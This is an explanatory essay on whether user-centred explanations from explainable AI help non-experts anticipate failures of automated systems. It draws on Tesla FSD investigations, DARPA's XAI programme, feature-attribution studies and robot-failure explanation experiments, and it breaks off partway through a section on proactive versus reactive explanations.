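# Whether user-centred explanations help non-experts anticipate failures of automated systems

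## Non-expert users and what it means to anticipate a failure

Many people now supervise automated systems that they did not build and could not repair. An automated system is a machine or program that carries out a task by itself while a person uses it, supervises it or depends on it. A car that steers and brakes on its own is one example. Suppose its driver is approaching a red light. The car has stopped correctly at almost every red light so far, and she has to judge whether it will stop at this one. If she wrongly relies on it, she may hit someone, but if she takes over at every junction, the automation does little for her. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which develops methods to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people, have proposed that explanations could improve such judgements. It is much less clear whether they do so for people without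 technical training.

Tesla owners face this judgement daily. Tesla tells drivers who use its driver-assistance feature, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to stay ready to intervene. In October 2025 NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into cars that had run red lights or driven against traffic with FSD engaged. The investigation covered an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and began with 58 reported incidents, which included 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Captive International's *Red light for Tesla as US regulators start autonomous vehicle investigation* relays the regulator's account of six crashes in which a car entered an intersection against a red light, in some cases apparently after coming to a complete stop. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which led investigators to think the problem might be repeatable. Tesla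 has since taken action there. A Model 3 also ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's own data confirmed that its driver assistance was on, as Lambert reported in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026).

Such events are rare relative to the distance these cars cover. According to Tesla's own figures, cited in Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, there were 1,579 serious collisions in 9.48 billion miles driven with FSD over twelve months in North America, or about one every six million miles. That rate is for cars with a driver supervising, so it excludes the errors that drivers caught in time. Because it is also an average, a driver can learn from it that serious collisions are uncommon, but not whether the junction in front of her resembles the one in Joppa.

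### The basic terms

A non-expert user is someone who uses a system without training in how it was built. The driver at the junction may have thirty years' experience of junctions and still be a non-expert. Instead of technical knowledge, she has a mental model, a working idea of how the car behaves and why, which she uses to predict what it will do next. In *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, Rehman (2026) describes the usual theory that explanations help people form mental models, and that with a better model people can anticipate the system's behaviour and evaluate its outputs.

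A mental model can give the right prediction for the wrong reason. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a test vehicle that consistently stopped when it came near a cyclist. The planning software had chosen a path that would have ended in a collision, and the car stopped only because an emergency braking procedure cut in at close range. The safety driver predicted every stop correctly but assumed that the car had detected the cyclist, and so did not know that the planning software had failed.

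An explanation is an account, in words, pictures or numbers, of why a system behaves as it does. A local explanation covers one decision, for example that the car is slowing because the light ahead is red. A global explanation covers general behaviour, for example that the car handles plain crossroads well and handles junctions where several signals hang side by side badly. A driver given a local explanation still has to generalise to junctions she has not reached yet, and a driver given a global one has to recognise, at speed, that the junction ahead is one the car handles badly.

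To anticipate a failure is to judge, before the outcome is known, that the system is likely to go wrong in a given case or kind of case. The judgement has to distinguish cases where the system is likely to fail from cases where it is not, because someone who expects the car to fail everywhere will foresee every failure but learn nothing about when to take over. Often the most useful thing to know is a failure pattern, a describable kind of case in which the system errs unusually often. The Joppa intersection was a very local failure pattern, if the investigators were right about it.

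### Anticipating, detecting, diagnosing, recovering

Discussions of explanation often conflate anticipating a failure with detecting it, diagnosing it and recovering from it. In the red-light example, suppose the car has stopped and is about to move off too early. The driver anticipates the failure if she knows the car has done this here before and keeps a foot over the brake as it pulls up. She detects it if she wasn't expecting it but notices the car rolling while the light is still red. She diagnoses it if she finds the cause, which might be that the software took the next lane's green arrow as its own signal. She recovers from it if she brakes before the car reaches the crossing traffic.

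These abilities require different information at different times. Diagnosis can usually wait, and it is largely a job for engineers with the car's logs or for a regulator. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA set out to assess whether FSD can accurately detect traffic signals, signs and lane markings and whether it responds to them appropriately. Failing to detect a red light and detecting it but driving on are different faults, though they look the same from the driver's seat. The driver doesn't need to tell them apart as long as she knows where the failures occur.

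Drivers have to detect a failure immediately, but detection is where they have the least help. According to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (2026), regulators said that many Tesla drivers in accidents had reported no warning before the car behaved erratically. In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining whether FSD detects when glare or dust has reduced visibility, and whether it then warns the driver properly. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which covers that investigation, also describes what researchers call automation complacency, in which people grow less vigilant when a car handles routine driving smoothly and find it harder to react quickly when something goes wrong. Anticipation is useful here because nobody watches every junction with full attention for years, but a driver who knows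 which junctions are risky can save her attention for those.

The abilities support one another. Once the safety driver in the MIT account knew why the car had been stopping for cyclists, he or she could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner in similar situations. Diagnosing the earlier stops helped the driver anticipate later ones, which left more time to recover. But having one ability does not guarantee the others. An engineer may correctly diagnose a crash that nobody anticipated, and a driver may anticipate a failure but still brake too late. A study that shows an improvement in one of the four therefore does not show that the others improved.

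### What explanations are supposed to achieve

Foreseeing errors is only one of the aims that researchers have claimed for XAI, and different people have different aims. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, consider the main goal to be making a model understandable to its stakeholders. Everyone who deals with a system has some use for understanding it, but mostly as a means to something else. Understanding is also easy to overestimate. Rehman notes that how well people say they understand a system is not a measure of how well they actually do.

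Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much accept wrong outputs, and people who trust it too little reject good ones. Appropriate trust helps anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a recommendation. Longo and colleagues give the example of doctors who use software to help with diagnosis, where a wrong answer can seriously harm a patient.

Developers can use explanations to debug a system by finding hidden biases in the training data, mislabelled examples, or parts of a network that they can remove. A common tool for this is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to one output.

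The people who want to contest a decision may never use the system themselves. Longo and colleagues point out that a bank that refuses a loan must be able to give the customer a clear reason, and American and European law both push banks to do this. An applicant who knows the reason can dispute it.

Anticipating failures matters to people who must supervise a system's next decision, such as a driver overseeing an automated car at a junction. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, wants to understand a decision that the bank has already made. An explanation may fully account for that refusal but give no indication of which applications the same model will get wrong next month. An explanation can therefore serve its intended purpose and still be useless for anticipating failures.

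In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues ask "explainable to whom?" and contrast the engineers of a self-driving car with its riders, who have different knowledge and want to know different things. They observe that most explainable AI in use serves AI engineers, and that developers tend to design explanations as if for readers like themselves.

### DARPA's programme and the goal of foresight

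One early programme, DARPA's XAI, set out to do otherwise. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, formulated the programme in 2015, began the research in 2017 and ended it in 2021. Gunning, Vorm and Wang (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, described its goal as enabling end users to better understand, trust and effectively manage AI systems. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, likewise described systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. Neither summary mentions foreseeing failures, although the programme's founding documents do.

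Gunning (2016), the programme's manager, briefed prospective bidders with slides titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They list the questions a user has about an opaque system, including when it succeeds and when it fails, beside what the same user could say once the system came with a proper explanation, including "I know when you succeed" and "I know when you fail". Another version of the slides puts these lines in the future tense ("I know when you'll fail"), which makes clear that Gunning meant prediction. In its formal call for proposals, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA wanted explanations of individual decisions, but it also wanted users to understand the system's overall strengths and weaknesses and how it would behave in the future.

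Knowing when a system would succeed or fail was a stated goal from the start, and DARPA did not expect it to follow automatically from explaining single decisions. The agency called explaining individual decisions the most basic capability and explaining a whole model's strengths and weaknesses a more advanced one. The most sophisticated capability would let users identify and correct mistakes, though DARPA conceded that correction might be beyond most machine learning of the day. Gunning's evaluation plan had separate entries for predicting what the system will do, predicting how to intervene, identifying errors and correcting them, all distinct from users' ratings of how clear an explanation was. Later writers have often merged these measures. DARPA acknowledged that measuring the effect of explanations was itself a research problem, and the choice of test for foresight remains contentious.

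DARPA's programme was meant for professionals, unlike the driver at the junction. Its examples were an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, and a test operator who must decide how to use a new autonomous system on future missions. Gunning pictured the operator reviewing the explanation after a mission and using it to decide what to delegate next time, which would leave time to think about how the system might fail. Both were still users rather than developers, a distinction Gunning maintained. In an interview for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), he said that new tools were already helping developers understand their systems, and that he was glad the programme had not focused on that.

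### Who counts as a non-expert

Non-experts have little in common beyond their lack of expertise. A safety driver, for example, sits in a test vehicle and takes over when it makes a mistake. She may know nothing about neural networks, but she expects failures because her job is to watch for them, and she sees the same system fail often enough to form a view of it.

A car owner, by contrast, knows his own roads and his own car, which has probably behaved well on nearly all his trips, so he has seen few failures to learn from. What he has learnt may go out of date when the manufacturer changes the software. Tesla, for example, released a new version of FSD in autumn 2025. He also has to supervise the car while doing other things drivers do, such as talking to passengers.

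The passenger in a driverless car may not know how to drive. Under the standard classification set out in Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, Tesla's FSD is a Level 2 system, which a driver must supervise, while Levels 4 and 5 have no human behind the wheel. A passenger without a steering wheel or pedals can do little in response to a warning about the next junction. Anticipating a failure helps her more before the trip, when she can decide whether to take the car in thick fog.

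A doctor using a diagnostic tool is a non-expert only about the tool. She may know far more about medicine than the engineers who built it, she can examine the patient, and she often has minutes to decide where a driver has a second or two. These advantages matter because, as Rehman reports from earlier research, the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it lets people verify the output. A doctor who learns that the software based its answer on a shadow in the left lung can look at the left lung, but the owner of the car has no comparable way to check, in the moment, whether its cameras have picked up the light.

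Different users can interpret the same number differently. Ehsan and colleagues cite fieldwork in which business analysts took an AI system's accuracy score as a verdict on its overall performance, while data scientists used it to infer the types of error the system made. The second interpretation is the useful one for anticipating failures, and it came from the people with technical training. Results from one group of users therefore need to be tested again before anyone applies them to another. A finding about safety drivers, for example, may not apply to owners.

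Opinion on whether explanations can help such people anticipate failures falls into roughly four camps. Some think developers' tools are enough, because engineers who understand a model can remove its faults before users encounter them. Others favour live explanations, which would show the driver what the software has registered while there is still time to act. A third group would rather teach people which kinds of cases a system tends to fail in before they rely on it. Sceptics think explanations mainly make people more confident and leave them about as bad as before at telling when the system is wrong.

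## Explanations built for developers, and what users cannot learn from them

The case for leaving explanations to developers is that they can fix the faults that explanations reveal. Suppose an explanation helps engineers discover that a car mistakes the next lane's green arrow for its own signal. They can correct the software in every car, and drivers then don't have to anticipate the fault. A warning only works if each driver reads it and remembers it at the right junction. Engineers can also make better use of explanations because they have the training data and thousands of recorded cases, and they can rerun the system on altered inputs.

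Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, used three online surveys to find out whether developers who build AI into software want explanations and benefit from them. In the first survey, 212 people, half of them students, rated how much they wanted explanations of AI-based software such as online search and navigation, and 116 of them also rated programs that do not depend on AI, such as email. Respondents with little affinity for technology wanted explanations of both kinds of software about equally. Those with more affinity, particularly people with a background in computer science, wanted less explanation of the conventional programs but about as much explanation of AI-based software as everyone else.

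Weber concludes that developers are a viable audience for XAI. They can usually work out how a conventional program behaves by using logs and debugging tools, but they lose much of that ability when the program uses AI. End users cannot see inside either kind of program, and Weber thinks people often need some technical expertise to form a mental model in which the presence of AI makes a difference. This is a good reason to build tools for developers, but a weaker one for neglecting end users, who also wanted explanations.

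The other two surveys tested LIME and SHAP, two popular feature attribution tools. Among 17 computer science students and professionals, about as many found the tools helpful as saw no immediate benefit. Two-thirds saw no benefit in deciding how much to trust a system. Half of the experienced developers thought the tools would help them find faults at least somewhat, while less experienced respondents were uncertain or sceptical.

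Weber then gave 21 people, two-thirds of them computer science students, a model that predicts Californian house prices and asked them to check whether it worked as intended. He had planted two faults. For a quarter of the expensive houses, he had replaced the income figures. He had also swapped the labels of longitude and number of households, so that a house's latitude appeared to matter a lot and its longitude hardly at all. Participants liked the tools and felt they understood the model, but only two found a planted fault with SHAP and only one with LIME.

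That is a poor result for tools meant to help builders, though the sample was small and inexperienced, and neither tool was designed specifically for debugging. Weber suspects that experienced developers use such tools mostly to confirm their existing hunches. Better tools might catch more faults, but the case for explanations aimed at developers would still have a gap, because people use a system before all its faults have been found. It would help if the explanations that engineers already have could also warn users in the meantime.

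### How a feature attribution works

A hypothetical lane-keeping system steers a car by finding the painted lines in images from a front camera. It works well for most of the day but fails when the sun is low, because glare washes out the lines. An engineer wants to know which parts of one image the system used to find the lane correctly.

With LIME, she would find out by experiment. The program divides the image into patches, makes many copies with different patches greyed out, and runs the lane-keeping system on each copy. It then fits the results with a simple formula in which every visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Copies that most resemble the original get more weight. The fixed amounts are the patches' scores, and colouring each patch by its score and laying the colours over the image produces a heat map.

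SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Suppose the system's confidence that it has found the lane is 0.9 when both painted lines are visible, 0.7 when only the left one is, 0.6 when only the right one is, and 0.2 when neither is. Revealing the left line first raises the confidence by 0.5, from 0.2 to 0.7. Revealing it second raises the confidence by 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.9. The left line's score is the average, 0.4. The same calculation gives the right line 0.3, and the two scores add up to the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. With more than two patches, the score of patch *i* is the average of *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) over all the orders in which the patches could be revealed, where *f* is the system's output and *S* is the set of patches revealed before *i*.

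The left line's score of 0.4 therefore means that revealing the left line in this image raised the system's confidence by 0.4 on average. It does not show whether the system found the lane correctly, since a system can be confident and wrong, or how it would perform with a fainter line. The two separate scores also do not show how the lines interact in this image. Either line alone gives the system much of its confidence, so losing one matters less than losing both. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, point out that attributions often leave out such interactions between features.

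### What an engineer can infer and a driver cannot

Suppose the finished heat map highlights the two painted lines. The engineer also has ten thousand other images in which a colleague has marked the lane's true position. She sorts them by the size of the system's error and finds that the large errors cluster shortly after sunrise and shortly before sunset. She then compares heat maps. In the successful images the high scores fall on the painted lines, but in the failures they fall on streaks of sunlight on the road. To check, she adds artificial glare to some of the successful images, and the system makes the same errors. She now has a failure pattern and a probable cause, and can retrain the system on more images with low sun.

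Most of this came from the test data. The errors showed her when the system fails, and the heat maps helped her work out why. Heat maps from drives at noon would have taught her nothing about how the system performs at sunset, however many she studied.

Suppose the manufacturer shows a driver only the heat map from the successful image. He correctly understands that the system used the painted lines. But a system that worked in any light could produce the same heat map for that image, so he cannot tell whether his car fails in low sun. The engineer could not tell from one image either. To infer the failure condition, the driver would have to see images taken in low sun, learn that the system had misplaced the lane in them, and see enough of them to rule out a one-off error.

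The heat map could even make his predictions worse. Once he has learnt that the car follows the painted lines, he might reasonably expect it to cope wherever he can see them. But on an evening drive, he may see the lines clearly through his sunglasses when the camera cannot.

### Why people read too much into explanations

The driver's mistake would be to treat an explanation of one case as a description of the whole system. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) provides some direct evidence that people do this. The researchers interviewed nine people without formal training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They showed participants a SHAP attribution for one applicant, Alex, and a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest changes that would have led to a different score. They also showed individual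 conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which trace how Alex's score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed the same. When asked to predict a second applicant's score using only Alex's explanations, all nine participants assumed that Alex's curves applied to other people.

Four participants also read too much into the attribution for Alex's own case. They took a feature's negative contribution as a sign of which way to change its value. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be too low and Alex should increase them. The attribution does not support this, because it measures what the current value contributed, not what a different value would do.

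Nine interviews are too few to show how common such errors are, but a larger study by some of the same researchers suggests that they are very common. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning. Each saw four types of explanation of medical risk predictions: a chart of how important each feature was to the model overall, a map of how the prediction changed with two features, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them.

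When an explanation contained enough information to judge a statement, participants judged correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with counterfactuals and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse when the right answer was "cannot infer". The best result was 39%, with counterfactuals, and guessing among the three options would give about 33%. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. With the importance chart and the model itself, participants who wrongly thought they could judge a statement were also more confident than those who saw that they could not.

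All of these explanations were faithful, meaning they stated the factors that actually produced the model's behaviour. Xuan and colleagues chose simple, transparent models to ensure this. The errors therefore came from what people inferred from correct information.

Some of the trouble might come from wording, because an engineer's explanation may use quantities that mean nothing to a driver. Ehsan and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by showing videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to 96 students on an AI course and 53 people with no AI background. The robots' actions were identical, but one robot's came with reasons in plain English, another's with a bare announcement of each move, and the third's with unlabelled Q-values, which are numbers estimating how much future reward each possible move would bring.

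The people with no AI background found the numbers the hardest to understand. Yet they did not rate the robot that gave them as less intelligent than the others, and some took its incomprehensible output as a sign of higher intelligence. Unfamiliar terms can therefore mislead users as well as leave them uninformed. Using familiar terms is not enough to prevent this, because the medical explanations that people found easiest to understand, the map and the importance chart, were also among the most likely to be over-interpreted. Translating the driver's heat map into the sentence "I am following the white lines" would make it easier to read but give him no information about low sun.

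This missing information is the most serious obstacle to anticipating failures. An explanation of a successful case may not mention when the system fails, and readers have to notice that omission themselves. The evidence that they miss it is indirect. In the medical study, Xuan and colleagues used only cases that the model had classified correctly, and asked participants what its explanations implied about features. The credit model in the 2026 study was 73% accurate, but Xuan and colleagues did not ask participants which cases it got wrong. Both studies show that people overlook gaps in explanations. They would plausibly overlook gaps about failure conditions too, but neither study tested that.

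Technical background helps in some ways. In Weber's surveys, experienced participants found LIME and SHAP easier to understand than inexperienced ones did. In the medical study, people with more education were better at spotting what an explanation left out. Knowledge of machine learning had no significant effect on this ability, but only seven of the 200 participants reported at least moderate knowledge, too few to show much about experts.

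The AI students in the robot experiment also read too much into the numbers. They rated the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand. Many believed that the numbers would help them debug it. One student thought that the robot seemed to know what it was doing, but admitted to having no idea what it would do next. As Ehsan and colleagues note, the numbers showed which moves the robot's program favoured but not why it favoured them. The experiment did not test people's predictions, so it does not show which group would have foreseen more failures. It does suggest that people with training in AI still misread explanations, though in different ways from people without it. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research that found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists. In the lane-keeping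 example, the engineer's main advantage over the driver was her test data.

### Whether the method or the presentation is at fault

Designers have to know where an explanation went wrong before they can repair it. Bove and colleagues distinguish failures in the system, which they define to include both the model and the tool that explains it, from failures that arise when users interpret a technically sound explanation. The table applies their categories to the invented lane-keeping system.

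| Where it arises | Type of failure | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Misleading: the output is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful | The heat map highlights the painted lines, but the system was following the kerb |
| System | Contradictory: explanations conflict with one another | LIME highlights the left line and SHAP the right |
| User | Mismatch: the explanation has the wrong form for the user's question | The driver wants to know whether to take over and gets a heat map |
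| User | Counterintuitive: the content conflicts with an expert's prior knowledge | A test driver who is sure the car follows the kerb rejects a correct heat map |
| User | Biased inference: the user draws an inaccurate conclusion | The driver assumes the car will cope wherever he can see the lines |

Explanations can contradict each other even when nothing is broken. LIME and SHAP can disagree while both are faithful because they make different assumptions, and some tools give different results each time because they generate their test inputs at random. Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first. Developers can do that without involving users, but to avoid a mismatch between explanations and users' questions, they have to find out what users want to know.

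The typology is less helpful for anticipating failures. It treats a wrong output as one more defect in the system, and the rest of the analysis assumes that outputs are accurate and explanations faithful. But wrong outputs matter most to someone supervising a car. A faithful heat map of a failure, with high scores on streaks of glare, would be more useful to the driver than any number of heat maps of successes, if he knew it showed a failure. Bove and colleagues warn that explaining a wrong output can do harm if the user doesn't suspect the error.

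Over-interpretation also doesn't fit neatly into the division between system and user. It looks like a user's error, but Xuan and colleagues argue that the explanation is partly at fault. They call such explanations leaky, by analogy with software that hides its complexity until someone needs to know a hidden detail. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on the question. The driver's heat map works well for showing what the system used in that image. It becomes leaky when he wants to know whether the car will cope this evening, because he would have to know how a heat map is made to see that he can't use it to predict that.

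If that is right, defenders of feature attribution can reasonably reply that the method does what it claims to do, and that the fault lies in presenting its results without their limits. One remedy is to show people more, but this did not reliably help when Xuan and colleagues put all three of Alex's explanations on one screen, even though together they answered every question the researchers had asked. Participants tended to stick with the explanation they liked best, treating the others as confirmation if they seemed to agree and ignoring them if they did not. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did little better, because it never pointed out what was wrong with the participant's original reasoning.

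The researchers then built Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that corrects the reasoning first. When a user asks a question, the chatbot uses a prepared description of each method's purpose, workings and limits to check whether the explanation on the screen can answer it. If it cannot, the chatbot explains why and then shows another explanation that can. For example, someone who asks which feature mattered most while looking at an ICE curve learns that the curve shows how the score responds to changes in one feature, not how much that feature contributed to the current score. The chatbot then shows a feature attribution.

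To test it, the researchers recruited people online, most of whom had little familiarity with AI, and analysed 316 responses. Each participant saw either feature attributions or ICE curves for two sample applicants. Some had only the explanation and a short note about it, some had a version of the chatbot that stated the limits but offered no further explanation, and some had the full chatbot. Then, without the chatbot, all participants answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the questions, the right answer was that the question could not be answered from the explanation.

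Participants given only a feature attribution and the note recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 49.7% for those who had used the limited chatbot and 65.7% for those who had used the full one. For ICE curves the figures were 16.4%, 34.3% and 60.6%. These are large gains from about seven minutes of conversation. Participants who had used the full chatbot also did better on questions that the explanation could answer, by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation, so the gains did not come simply from teaching people to answer "cannot tell" to everything.

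So presentation accounts for much of the problem, but not all of it. Participants still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions straight after the conversation, when they had nothing else to attend to. They had also been required to ask the chatbot at least five questions about each sample applicant, which a driver on the way to work is unlikely to do. The researchers did not test whether the lesson lasted or carried over to other kinds of explanation.

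A conversation like this could remove the driver's false reassurance by teaching him that a heat map of one successful image is no evidence about low sun. He might then be more careful in the evening. But he would be just as uncertain about rain, tunnels and roadworks, so he still couldn't tell when he most needed to be attentive. The full chatbot worked better than the limited one because it could run another method on the credit model and offer another explanation. More heat maps would not help the driver in the same way. To tell him that the system fails in low sun, a chatbot would need test results from the engineer or from someone else who had recorded the system's errors at sunset.

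## How explanations are designed around users' questions

Designers of user-centred explanations start with the decision users have to make and the questions they ask about it. They then find out where the system fails, choose the content, wording and timing of the explanation to suit what users need to know and do, test it with those users, and revise it. In this way they try to work out in advance facts like the one the driver in low sun needed, which a heat map of an image the system handled correctly could not have given him.

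Suppose a household robot clears the table after dinner, carrying plates, mugs and glasses to the kitchen one at a time. Every evening its owner, who has no technical training, decides whether to leave it alone, stay and watch, or move some of the things herself. To help her, an explanation has to indicate which items the robot is likely to drop or leave behind, and she needs it before she decides. Knowing how the robot finds its way round the chairs wouldn't change what she does, though she may be curious about it.

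### What people ask

The designers could start by asking owners what they want to know. In *Information that matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2025) did this for two other systems. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, half about an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work and half about a wristband that raises an alarm when an elderly wearer falls. The participants were people such systems might affect, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, pensioners and care workers. Each had to vote on whether to adopt the system, and could first question a researcher for two 15-minute periods. In the second period they also had a list of sample questions, shortened from the XAI Question Bank, which other researchers had gathered from AI developers and designers.

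Participants asked 187 questions about the system itself, 89 about how people would use it, 69 about its background and 43 about its data. Only about one in eight of these questions (51) were about errors, limitations or reliability. The other questions varied by system. Almost all the questions about what information the system used came from people considering the employment algorithm. Of the 31 questions about practical operation, 30 were about the wristband, such as whether it was waterproof. People who saw high risks wanted to know why an institution was introducing the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked.

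Even when users ask about errors, they may not be asking how to predict them. One care worker wanted to know how quickly she could mark a supposed fall as a false alarm on the wristband. The answer would help her recover from a mistake, but to predict false alarms, she would also need to know which movements cause them. Similarly, the robot's owner might ask how to restart it after it drops a plate without asking which plates it drops.

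Most participants did not feel they understood the system better after getting answers to their own questions. Four reported better understanding and six worse, in some cases because they had realised during the conversation how much they didn't know. Nine became more confident in their vote. Schmude and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict what the systems would do.

The explanation people want also depends on whether the system's answer surprised them. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill showed people scenarios in which a program that sorts texts into categories gave either an expected or an unexpected answer. When the answer was expected, most people wanted no explanation, and the others mostly wanted to know which features of the text had led to it. People agreed less about unexpected answers. Those who described their preferred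 explanation in their own words leaned slightly towards an account of the program's internal workings, but those who chose from a list were more divided. Designers could therefore reach different conclusions about what users want depending on the format of the questionnaire.

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, similarly found that people wanted a robot that helps clean a kitchen to explain its actions in surprising situations. They preferred short explanations that stated what the robot intended and which circumstances had influenced it. The researchers then devised one algorithm to identify surprising actions and another to compose the explanations.

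Waiting until users are surprised before explaining is a sensible way to avoid pestering them, but it is poorly suited to warning them. The table-clearing robot looks normal as it rolls towards a glass it is about to knock over. Its owner is surprised only when the glass breaks, so the explanation would come too late to save that glass.

### Finding the limits and putting them into words

The designers can learn from interviews what owners wonder about, but they have to run the robot to find its limits. Suppose that in trials it picks up 98 of 100 plates and mugs but only 61 of 100 clear glasses, because its depth camera often detects what is behind the glass instead. The owner can use this pattern to anticipate failures, and the designers have to decide how much of it to mention. They could report only that the robot failed to pick up a glass, or add that its camera does not detect clear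 glass well.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova tested this choice in two experiments with a simulated robot that moved household objects, such as a milk carton, from one place to another. In both, the robot could fail for six reasons. Its arm could not reach the object if it was too far away or too close to other things. The robot could not detect the object if it was missing or hidden, and could not complete the journey if it had lost track of its own position or its motors were malfunctioning.

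In the first experiment of *Explainable AI for System Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020) recruited 45 people online and divided them into three groups. Everyone watched three successful robot runs followed by twelve failures, and after each failure tried to identify which action had failed and choose a remedy. One group received no explanations. Another learnt only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not detect the object. The third group also learnt the context, for example that something was hiding the object.

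Both kinds of explanation helped people identify the failed action and choose a remedy. But people who knew the context chose the right remedy significantly more often than those who knew only the action, and only they found the choice easier than people without explanations did.

The second experiment in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) added history, meaning the last step the robot had completed. A history explanation might be that the robot had finished scanning the objects in front of it before it failed to find the right one. There were now five groups: no explanation, action only, action with context, action with history, and all three. The researchers recruited 80 people, who first diagnosed six failures without explanations. Ten made no mistakes and were excluded on the assumption that they were not novices. The other 70 then diagnosed twelve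 more failures with whatever explanation their group received, and the researchers measured how much each person improved.

Explanations with context helped people identify the cause significantly better than no explanation or the action alone. They also helped people choose remedies better than no explanation did, but the researchers did not report a significant advantage over the action alone, although they had in the first experiment. History helped with both tasks compared with no explanation, though its overall effect on remedies was not significant. Das and colleagues recommend combining context and history. The combination was particularly useful for faults with no visible sign, such as malfunctioning motors, where it improved on no explanation for both cause and remedy. With only 13 to 15 people in each group, the experiment provides little evidence about whether history helps once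 people know the context.

Context probably made the difference because one failed action can have several causes, each with its own remedy. If the robot cannot find the milk, someone may have to fetch it from another room or may only have to move the cereal box in front of it. Users who know only which action failed can't tell which remedy is needed, but they can if they also know that something is hiding the milk. A picture of the scene can sometimes reveal the cause too, but probably not when the fault is inside the robot, which may be why explanations were especially valuable for those faults.

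Das and colleagues wrote these explanations by hand, which would be impractical for every failure in every home. They therefore trained a neural network to generate them one word at a time from data such as the robot's speed, its distance from the object, the names of nearby objects and the status of each action. In the first study, the network reproduced the intended sentence exactly in 89.7% of cases. In the second, it was trained on 60 simulations in a kitchen and tested on failures in an office, where 81.81% of its explanations were exactly right.

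Another 41 people tried to diagnose the office failures with handwritten explanations, generated ones or none. The generated explanations made people significantly better at identifying causes. For remedies, the improvement was significant with handwritten explanations (p = 0.038) but fell just short with generated ones (p = 0.060). The study found no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation and concluded that the generated ones were just as effective, but groups of 12 to 15 people are a little too small to support that conclusion. The researchers had also picked the best of ten trained networks by its performance on the same office simulations, which probably inflated its results.

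The network's mistakes matter because people act on what it writes. It sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others, which would lead someone to move the wrong thing. In the first study, it described a motor fault as normal movement 19.6% of the time, and an owner who read that would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Large language models write more fluent explanations, but *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees these match the robot's actual reasoning. It also cites a user study in which people found such explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than sentences built from fixed templates. For the table-clearing robot, a slightly clumsy template that gives the right cause would be safer.

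### Why good diagnosis is not foresight

These experiments show that ordinary people can help a stopped robot if they know why it stopped, but not that they could have predicted it would stop. After the three successful runs at the start, every case was a failure, and participants knew it. They never had to look at a kitchen before the robot moved and judge whether it would succeed. Participants who were given explanations also got a new one for every failure, so the experiments did not show what they would have remembered without it.

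Some of the explanations might nevertheless help users with later tasks. Someone who learns that the robot failed because a box hid the milk can look for the same problem before the robot's next attempt. Knowing only that the robot could not find the milk would not tell her what to look for. Context could therefore help people anticipate failures with visible causes, but it would help less with faults such as malfunctioning motors, which people cannot see beforehand. To test this, an experimenter would have to show people new scenes, including some that the robot handles well, and ask them to predict the result.

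### Explaining before or after a failure

The owner could learn about clear glasses before dinner, as the robot reaches for one, or after it has broken one. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) distinguishes explanations given before an event (*t*<sub>E</sub> < *t*<sub>X</sub>), during it (*t*<sub>E</sub> = *t*<sub>X</sub>), and after it (*t*<sub>E</sub> > *t*<sub>X</sub>), where *t*<sub>E</sub> is the time of the explanation and *t*<sub>X</sub> is the time of the event it explains.

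In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared explanations given before and after a robot's failure. The robot had to pick up a screw and put it in a tray to complete a kit of gearbox parts. It was programmed with a behaviour tree, which breaks a task into steps and controls their order. In the reactive version, the robot tried a step, failed, and then named the step. For the proactive version, the researchers added checks on the conditions each step depends on, such as whether the tray was within reach. If a check failed, the robot announced the problem and what it would be unable to do as a result, before attempting the step.

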